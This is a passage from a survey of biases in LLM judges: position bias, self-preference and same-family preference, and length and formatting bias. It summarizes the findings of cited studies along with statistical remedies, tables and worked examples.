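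If one output is better by 0.5, an unbiased judge would prefer it with probability 0.622. The biased judge prefers it with probability 0.786 when it comes first and only 0.426 when it comes second. The average of the two, 0.606, does not depend on order but understates the gap between the outputs.

Cai and colleagues prove that this average always puts the better output ahead but always pulls the probability towards 0.5. This pull grows with b: at b = 4.7, the same gap of 0.5 would give an average of 0.505. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids the problem. In the example, the log-odds are 1.3 and −0.3, which average to exactly 0.5, and half their difference is b. But this method requires a probability for each order, which a single verdict doesn't provide.

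### News summaries in two layouts

In the most detailed recent test of order effects, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four open-weight models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries were all about the same length, so that length would have little effect on the verdicts. Four LLM judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article, 1,200 pairs in all, in both orders. The researchers also tested placing the article before and after the two summaries.

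With no tie option, the judges flipped on 24 to 53% of pairs:

| Judge | Article placed | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Consistent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15% | 12% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8% | 40% | 51% |
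| GPT-OSS-120B | before | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | after | 11% | 12% | 76% |

The judges usually favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after. This held in seven of the eight settings, though by only one percentage point for GPT-OSS-120B with the article last. Moving the article reversed the bias for three of the four judges, so an estimate of b from one prompt layout may have the wrong sign for another. Neither layout was better for every judge.

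Some of these flips come from random variation rather than position. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts with the article last, GPT-OSS-120B changed 15% of its verdicts, GPT-5-mini 13%, DeepSeek 4% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Random variation could therefore account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120B's 24% flip rate in that layout, but very little of GPT-4o-mini's 46%.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. The consistent verdicts fit this explanation, since they almost never formed a cycle in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The pairs whose verdicts flipped with order were hardly more similar in wording than the others, but similar wording is a poor sign of similar quality. Nobody rated the summaries, so the study can't show whether the flipped pairs were close in quality.

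### Offering a tie

Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option to plain overall preference judgments increased order disagreements in six of the eight settings. They had counted a pair as an order disagreement if the judge chose the same slot twice or declared a tie in only one order. A tie option should help if a judge picks a slot because it can't choose between two outputs, and for GPT-5-mini with the article first, the share of pairs where the judge chose the same slot twice did fall from 27% to 13%. But on another 26% of pairs, it chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other.

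Adding an "Equal" option can change a judge's verdicts even if the judge almost never chooses it. DeepSeek chose "Equal" for only one of the 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the option was added.

The tie option worked better alongside a method that Zarei and colleagues call reflection. The judge first analyses each summary on its own for factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compares the two summaries on each criterion with both analyses in the prompt. The judge uses the same analyses for both orders, so order can't influence them.

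Adding both "Equal" and reflection to criterion-by-criterion judging cut order disagreement by 44 to 65%. However, without them, criterion-by-criterion judging usually had more disagreement than a plain forced choice. Compared with plain forced choice, criterion-by-criterion judging with both additions reduced disagreement in seven of the eight settings, for example from 53% to 18% for DeepSeek with the article first. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%.

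Adding the tie option greatly reduced the judges' resolution. With both reflection and a tie option, they named a consistent winner in only 9 to 29% of criterion-level comparisons, compared with 37 to 73% with reflection alone. They chose "Equal" in both orders in 51 to 67%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would pass the swap test perfectly but rank nothing. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell how many of the judges' ties were correct.

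The remaining disagreement was highest for informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. Two summaries of equal length can include different facts, and the judge has to decide which facts matter. Allowing ties also did not remove every judge's bias. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot both times in 42 to 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random choice.

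Forcing a judge to choose, however, hides how many pairs are really tied. A judge that picks A 60% of the time may slightly prefer A on every pair, or it may prefer A more strongly on half the pairs and have no preference on the rest. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these two cases.

### Estimates for individual judges

BayesJudge is a statistical model that separates the quality of two outputs, A and B, from the biases of the people and LLM judges who compare them. For each pair, it estimates how much better one output is and how likely a tie is. Each judge has a bias term whose sign flips when the order of the outputs is swapped. If the judges saw only one order, a preference for A would be indistinguishable from a preference for A's position.

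Zhang and colleagues applied it to pairs of SummEval summaries. Their bias parameter is half of b, so the table doubles their estimates:

| Judge | b | First slot twice (pairs) | Second slot twice (pairs) | Second slot's chance of beating an equal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | 99% |

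The last column excludes ties. For GPT-4o-mini, the quick formula gives ½ × ln(27/273) = −1.16, almost the same as the full model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it gives −3.3 instead of −4.7, but the −3.3 depends on a single first-slot pair. With either value, Haiku's choice between two similar summaries depends almost entirely on their order. DeepSeek's estimate is consistent with no bias.

The prompt in this experiment placed the article before the summaries, so the favoured second slot was farther from the article. GPT-4o-mini had shown the same preference in the news study, where it was the only exception to the pattern. Judges therefore do not always favour the summary closer to the article. Pooling these three judges would not have cancelled their biases either, since none of them favoured the first slot.

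A judge's position bias on one task does little to predict its bias on another. In the audit of 21 judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away. The judges ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Models built to reason before answering also showed bias, with GPT-5.4 at 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 at 9.4. These figures measure only the net preference for one slot, so they miss flips toward the first slot that are offset by flips toward the second.

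Two of the most repeatable judges in the audit, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the most position bias, at 19.2 and 12.5 points. Their test-retest reliability was at least 0.95, meaning that they nearly always gave the same verdict when they judged the same pair again. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is possible because position bias, like severity, can recur on every call, so only changing the order reveals it.

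Correcting for position also doesn't determine whose standard the verdicts should match. BayesJudge learns each human rater's habits too, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well it predicted a rater's withheld test labels. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to the other raters' labels pulled the model towards the experts' idea of quality, raising accuracy from 44% to 65% for SummEval's experts but lowering it from 69% to 42% for the crowdworkers.

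### Order effects in absolute scoring

Position bias can also affect absolute scoring, where the judge sees only one text at a time. A rubric that describes the scores from 1 to 5 is a list of options, and a judge may favour those near the top or bottom. Counting the scores wouldn't reveal this, because if a judge gives many 5s and the 5 is listed last, the texts may be good or the judge may favour the last option.

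Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separate the two explanations with a balanced-permutation test. For a five-point rubric, the judge scores each text ten times, with the options in these orders:

- 1-2-3-4-5 and its four rotations (2-3-4-5-1, 3-4-5-1-2 and so on)
- 5-4-3-2-1 and its four rotations

Every score then appears twice in each position. A judge that always gives a certain text a 4 picks each position twice in ten runs. An unbiased judge should therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve.

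The test covered six open-weight judges and four datasets. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 12% of the time and the last 31%. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were close to even. The bias was usually weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

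The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. This is another reason to score each criterion in a separate call.

Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with people mainly for the judges with strong biases. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human scores on SummEval was 0.08 higher than with ten calls in the usual order. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the overall gain and five gave 87%, so using all ten is more useful for measuring the bias than for everyday scoring. Part of the gain may come from averaging over different prompts, since ten calls with the same prompt at temperature zero return nearly identical results.

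Rankings changed even where correlations barely did. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, once using the average over balanced orders and once using the usual order. The top response differed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21 to 38%, so many of these differences probably reflect close scores and random variation. A team that uses a judge to pick the best output will still get a different winner on many prompts depending on which method it uses.

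### Choosing a remedy for pairwise comparisons

The remedies differ in cost and in what they do to the size of a quality gap. This table returns to the judge with b = 0.8 and a true gap of 0.5, for which the unbiased win rate is 0.622:

| Method | Calls for 1,000 pairs | Expected win rate of the better output |
|---|---|---|
| Better output always first | 1,000 | 0.786 |
| Better output always second | 1,000 | 0.426 |
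| One order per pair, chosen at random | 1,000 | 0.606 |
| Both orders, each flip counted as half a win | 2,000 | 0.606 |
| Both orders, flipped pairs discarded | 2,000 | 0.731 |
| One random order per pair, 200 pairs swapped, b fitted | 1,200 | 0.622 |

Randomizing the order requires no extra judge calls and is enough for deciding which of two systems is better over many pairs. Any single verdict can still depend on the order, so choosing between two particular outputs requires judging them in both orders.

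Discarding pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped exaggerates the gap between the outputs, because the remaining pairs are those on which the judge happened to give the same verdict in both orders. Under the model, discarding them doubles the log-odds in favour of the better output. Counting a flip as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, avoids this but doesn't show whether the judge found the outputs equal or just preferred one position.

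Fitting the position bias b keeps every verdict and recovers the full gap if the model is right. With 200 swapped pairs of equally good outputs, an estimated b of 0.8 would have an uncertainty range of about 0.55 to 1.05. The range would be wider if one output in each pair were clearly better. Swapping isn't necessary if a judge compares three systems with A before B, B before C and C before A, because adding the three log-odds cancels the quality differences and leaves 3b. But if every new system comes first and is compared only with the same baseline, no model can separate b from a real advantage over the baseline.

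The main risk is assuming that a judge has one constant b. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose bias varied from pair to pair. As that variation grew, the rank correlation between the fitted and true rankings fell from 0.97 to 0.93, but the model still did better than a version that ignored order. Their model also leaves out ties, which may depend on order. Because b can change sign when the prompt layout changes, it needs a new estimate for each combination of judge, task and prompt.

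"Equal" with reflection takes the most model calls of any option. Comparing 1,000 separate pairs in both orders would take up to 4,000 calls, half of them for the analyses. Pairs that share outputs need fewer analyses. For example, four summaries of one article need four analyses and twelve comparisons. This method suits decisions in which a wrong winner is worse than no winner. If the goal is to rank systems, a forced choice in random order, with b fitted from a swapped subset, takes far fewer calls and keeps the small differences that ties would erase.

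## Self-preference: when a judge grades its own outputs

Self-preference is harder to test for than position bias, which can be checked by swapping the order of two outputs, because a judge that favours its own answers may be biased, or its answers may really be better.

### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Independent gold labels, which might come from people or an answer key, favour the judge's answer on 60 of them. Only the excess of 10 points is a candidate for bias. The verdicts might break down like this:

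| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer better | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Own answer worse | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The excess is the 16 undeserved wins minus the 6 deserved wins that the judge missed. It can be a misleading measure of bias because these errors offset each other. An unbiased judge that gets 20% of pairs wrong would pick its own answer 48 + 8 = 56 times, four fewer than the correct 60. If its answers were better on only 10 questions, the same judge would pick them 8 + 18 = 26 times, an excess of 16. Ordinary errors pull the count towards 50, so an unbiased judge can appear to favour its own answers if they are usually worse, or to undervalue them if they are usually better.

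Looking only at the 40 pairs where the judge's answer is worse avoids this offsetting. The judge picked its own answer in 16 of them (40%). This figure needs its own baseline, because a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognize a better answer, whoever wrote the worse one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much apparent self-preference is ordinary error by replacing the judge's answer with a third model's answer that is also worse than the rival's. Suppose a judge picks its own worse answer in 16 of 40 pairs (40%) and the substitute in 14 (35%). Ordinary error then explains 35 of the 40 percentage points, and only the remaining 5 points, or two pairs, suggest self-preference.

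### Recognition and familiarity

Early explanations focused on whether models can recognize their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that leading models both recognized and favoured their own outputs. Models that were better at recognizing their outputs also favoured them more, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and self-preference. The correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive writing style could make a model more likely both to recognize its own text and to prefer it.

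The other main explanation doesn't require the judge to recognise its own writing. A model's outputs usually consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked self-preference to this in 2024. If judges favour probable text whoever wrote it, they will tend to favour their own outputs, and they should also favour those of models that write similarly.

### Measuring the excess with gold labels

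*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as how much a judge favored its own answers beyond what the gold labels supported. The gold labels were majority verdicts from three LLM judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with another model's on 500 items from each of three datasets. They judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities.

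Without gold labels, a judge that prefers its own answers because they are better can look biased. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's on 52.3% of items, while Llama preferred Qwen's on 50.0%. The gold labels favoured Qwen's answers on 54.5%, more often than either judge did.

Small models had the largest excesses. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the excess was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B. Training a model to reason didn't remove the excess, which was 4.8 points for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 2.6 points for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B.

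Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but ordinary judging errors could produce the same pattern. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If the gold labels favoured the smallest Qwen model's answers on only 8% of items, choosing at random would make it pick its own answers 42 percentage points more often than the gold labels do.

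The small excesses are also uncertain. If a judge and the gold labels disagree on a quarter of 500 items, the excess has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gold labels aren't perfect either. They agreed with people on 74 of the 100 pairs checked, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

Position bias complicates the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among pairs where the model chose the same answer in both orders, it chose its own 96.6% of the time, compared with 88% according to the gold labels. But its choice changed with the order on more than 45% of pairs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those pairs from the 96.6% figure. Excluding them exaggerates a real difference in quality, which could explain the entire gap between 96.6% and 88%.

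### How much survives the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier experiments, including Chen's and Panickssery's. They report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control across 37,448 comparisons, 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed zero or negative self-preference.

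In the 50 tests of open-weight models, judges picked their own worse answers 39% of the time on average, a surplus of about 5 percentage points over the control. The 10.4% figure seems to come from averaging the percentage reductions across these tests. Tests where the surplus became negative count as reductions of more than 100%, so the figure understates what remains for the judges that do favour themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65% of the time and still had a surplus of 23 points.

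The control also reverses the conclusion about model size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that Chen and colleagues had also used:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Picks its own worse answer | Surplus over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
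| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's choices were close to random, and it picked another model's worse answer as often as its own. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they also found that more capable models showed no less self-preference.

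The size trend could still be partly an artefact. A strong model's losing answers may lose by less than the substitutes do, so a judge would sometimes be right to prefer its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy, and found consistent but noisier results. The control could also remove too much if a substitute comes from the judge's own family, because a judge that favours related models will favour the substitute too.

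In tests on the summaries from the 2024 self-recognition research, GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries 47 to 49% of the time, but it picked other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Each test used only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels. If GPT-5 favoured summaries from its own family, it would have labelled only the plainly bad GPT-4 summaries as worse, which would help to explain why GPT-4 rejected them more often. Even so, the results weaken the case that recognition leads judges to favour their own work.

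### Differences between judges

Some judges underrate themselves. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had several models judge their own and one another's answers to Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Self-ratings ranged from 38% below the average rating from the other judges (GPT-4o) to 90% above it (GLM-4-Flash).

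These are percentages of a rating, so they can't be compared with the percentage-point excesses above. Ordinary error may also explain part of GLM-4-Flash's result. A judge that often guesses rates every model near the middle, so a weak model would rate itself higher than better judges do.

In the news-summary study, where GPT-OSS-120B was both a writer and a judge, Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference relative to the other judges. But *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) found self-preference in five of six judges. It was strongest in Gemma 4 26B and close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5. Opposite biases may cancel out in Haiku's average, because Pombal, Rei and Martins had earlier found that it strongly favoured its own programming answers but disfavoured its own medical ones. A judge that shows no self-preference on one mix of tasks may therefore still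 show it on another.

### Judges from the same family

A judge that never sees its own outputs may still favour those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models from 2024. Judges from each family compared all four families' answers to 194 prompts, two at a time and in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. If the order changed the winner, each answer got half a win.

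The obvious approach is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at +16 points, and Yi looked neutral, at −0.4. But these figures mostly reflected quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. It is more informative to take one family's answers and compare the support they get from different judges:

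| Family of the answers | Win rate with same-family judge | Average win rate with other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Every model family scored higher with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points. The family effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. A statistical model can represent it as an interaction between judge and candidate.

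Differences in judging error may still explain part of it. Half-wins pull win rates towards 50%, and the judges flipped at different rates. Yi's judge flipped on 53% of pairs and gave its own family a win rate of almost exactly 50%. Qwen's judge flipped least often, on 42% of pairs, so it would show more of Qwen's real advantage than the other judges did. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because its judge raised the win rate of Gemma's own answers from below 50% to above 50%.

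Awuni and colleagues also tested the familiarity explanation by measuring the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average probability per token was about 0.50 for same-family answers and 0.25 for others. Adding this measure to their regression reduced the same-family effect by 61%. That fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because a third factor could make an answer more predictable and also raise the judge's score. To test whether familiarity causes the effect, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

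Other results on model families are smaller or mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison for feedback on stories. The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On task accuracy, each gave its own model a slightly higher score than the other judge did. On description quality, the Gemini judge gave GPT-5.4 0.58, while GPT-5.4 gave itself 0.48. The Gemini judge scored most descriptions more generously, so its higher score for Gemini's own descriptions (0.67, against 0.60 from GPT-5.4) isn't evidence of favouritism.

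Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and a judge may favour a model trained on its own outputs. Researchers call this preference leakage. Familiarity would explain it, since the trained model picks up the judge's phrasing. The models' names may not reveal the connection, so someone choosing a judge needs to know which models generated the candidate's training data, as well as who built the candidate.

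### Remedies

Telling a judge to avoid self-preference may have no effect. Barzdukas and colleagues gave this instruction to Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and the instruction corrected none of the model's unjustified choices.

They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. They built one version from the average difference in activity between biased and unbiased verdicts, and found another by numerical optimization. Steering corrected up to 97% of the unjustified choices, but it also reversed many good ones. The last column of this table applies their rates to the 100 pairs in the example at the start of this section, leaving unchanged the six pairs where the judge undervalued its own answer:

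| Method | Unjustified own choices corrected | Justified own choices reversed | Correct choices of the rival reversed | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 78% |
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% | 41% |
| Steering, optimized | 97% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78% |

Steering with the average difference mostly made the judge reject its own summaries, whether they were good or bad. Fine-tuning was less damaging, but it would leave accuracy in the example unchanged because it would add as many errors as it corrected. Users of a closed judge can't use either method because they can't change its activations or weights.

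Having the judge reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Roytburg and colleagues found that, measured against their control, reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

Rewriting both answers in one style has more support. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. But part of the drop may come from how the excess is measured. If rewriting narrows the quality gap between two answers, the gold win rate moves towards 50%. This shrinks the excess of a judge that often guesses, even if its self-preference doesn't change. Rewriting also hides differences in style that readers may care about, so it suits tests of content better than tests of writing.

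Fine-tuning both models on the same conversations also reduced the excess, from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. This is rarely practical because it changes the models being compared.

The average opinion of a panel of judges can also be used to correct self-preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust how much each verdict moves a model's rating, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. Training pulled every judge towards the panel's average. On a new set of 100 prompts, the gap between a judge's rating of its own model and the other judges' average ranged from −21% to +56% before the correction and from −15% to +4% after it. The average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence for the method because the training was designed to shrink the gap between judges.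 The method can't correct a bias that most of the judges share, and may reinforce it.

A simpler option is to use a judge from a family that has no candidate in the comparison. This removes the direct conflict of interest but not the judge's other biases, and it works only if no candidate was trained on the judge's outputs. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the outputs is also a sensible precaution. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that showing real names lowers self-preference in large models and raises it in small ones.

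If no capable outside judge exists, a panel with one judge from each candidate's family reduces the effect of self-preference. With four equally weighted judges, the differences that Awuni and colleagues measured would add between 0.9 and 2.1 points to each family's win rate. Because every family gains, the largest advantage of one over another would be about 1.3 points, down from as much as 8.4 with a single judge.

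An unbalanced panel loses this protection. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel. Removing any one family from a balanced panel also changed 2 to 13% of outcomes, so not all of those differences reflect favouritism. Taking the lower of two judges' scores, as in the test with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, stops either judge from inflating its own family's scores, but either can still mark down a rival.

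## Length, style and other surface features

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may be rewarding the content or the length itself. Published results on length preference seem to conflict. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), early work found that LLM judges favoured longer answers more than people did. In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues reported that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided pairs. But in June 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and the verdicts of 21 judges. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), Polo, Wang and colleagues found that six judges undervalued long answers compared with people.

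### What counts as length bias

Whether a judge is biased towards longer answers depends on the standard its verdicts are meant to match. Suppose an LLM judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the longer one 62 times. People pick the longer one 70 times, and the longer answer is better in 55 pairs according to an answer key. The judge then picks the longer answer too rarely if it is meant to match people, but too often if it is meant to match the key.

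The choice of standard also affects how to correct the judge. Adjusting this judge until it picked the longer answer only 50 times would widen its gap with people from 8 picks to 20.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias on pairs of answers where the better one is known. The bias is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 70% has a length bias of 15 percentage points. Unlike a count of how often the judge picks the longer answer, this measure doesn't rise just because most of the better answers are long.

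### Comparisons with human preferences

Polo and colleagues built Bridge, a statistical model that relates judges' scores to people's. They applied it to the human-scored responses of BigGen Bench and to 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The table shows how a feature shifts each judge's log-odds, relative to people's preferences, when it increases by one standard deviation:

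| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |

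On Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length lowers the odds that GPT-4.1 prefers an answer by about 42% relative to what human preferences imply. A negative effect like this means that the judge gives length less weight than people do, though it may still favor longer answers. Effect sizes aren't comparable between judges because they also depend on how confident each judge's score probabilities are.

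The prompts may have contributed. On Chatbot Arena, the prompt for the three open judges (Llama, Selene and Prometheus) defined a good answer as concise, while the prompt for the GPT judges did not. Both groups of judges undervalued length, so this instruction can't be the whole explanation. Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges undervalued creativity because they had no instruction to value it, but the open judges' prompt included an instruction to consider creativity where needed.

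Random error is a more serious problem for the length result. In effect, Bridge checks whether people rate longer answers higher than shorter ones that got the same judge score. Suppose people tend to like longer answers, and a judge's scores equal theirs plus random error. Among the answers that the judge scored 3, people will have scored some 2 and others 4. The longer answers are more likely to be the 4s, so the judge will seem to undervalue length even though its errors are unrelated to length. This is regression to the mean again, and it could explain part of the negative estimates.

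*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the choices of twelve LLM judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, while people chose it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did.

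For overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than people did. The excess ranged from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. Across languages, it was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly negative in Hindi, where people favoured longer answers especially often.

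Random errors by the judges can't explain this excess, because they would pull the judges' 64.9% towards 50%. Errors in the human labels could explain some of it, since only one annotator labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it.

The two studies had only two judges in common, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of judges may explain part of the conflict. The human raters also differed. Chatbot Arena's users vote as they please, while the PRIMEAPE annotators were trained, checked facts when needed and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. Careful readers may be less impressed by length. Both studies are observational, because nobody changed an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

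### Results without human ratings

The near-zero result from Norman and colleagues is also observational. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and the largest correlation for any of the 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. This raw correlation combines the effects of length and quality, so a judge whose verdicts don't correlate with length would still be overrating longer answers if they were worse on average, or underrating them if they were better.

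The values are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by 0.01 to 0.02, although the 21 results aren't independent because every judge saw the same pairs. The audit showed each pair in both orders, so any preference for length would have cancelled out if the calculation swapped the answers without also reversing the length difference. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from their single rubric.

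Zarei and colleagues had each model rewrite its news summaries until they were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary then won 57% of decided pairs, down from 74%, and the correlation between length and verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16. The average difference in length between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one.

However, this experiment changed content along with length, because the rewriting prompt invited the model to add important details when a draft was too short. The original instruction set only a maximum length, and the median first draft from GLM-4.5-Air, one of the four models, was 23% of the target. A summary that short must leave out facts that a longer one could include, so the judges may have been right to prefer the longer one. The drop from 74% to 57% therefore shows that unequal lengths can dominate a comparison of summaries, but not how much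 of the original preference was unjustified.

### Changing length or formatting alone

*Judging the Judges*, from April 2026, comes closest to testing length alone. It paired each of 50 answers with a version about 2.8 times as long that was meant to add no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. It also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text.

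The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

| Judge | Longer version (points) | Markdown version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error for length could be up to 27 points. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding, but the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no preference. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of pairs, so they could still recognize useful length.

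Answers with equal content should tie, so these scores show that the judges have a length bias. People might also prefer the padded answers, though, so the scores don't establish whether the judges differ from people.

In a small human check on formatting, two annotators preferred markdown in an average of 57% of 30 pairs. Four of the judges preferred it in 73 to 97% of pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. With so few pairs, the difference between 57% and 73% could be chance, but 97% is far above the human figure. The result agrees with Bridge's finding that judges overvalue bold text on Chatbot Arena, and it is stronger evidence because the content stayed the same.

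### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

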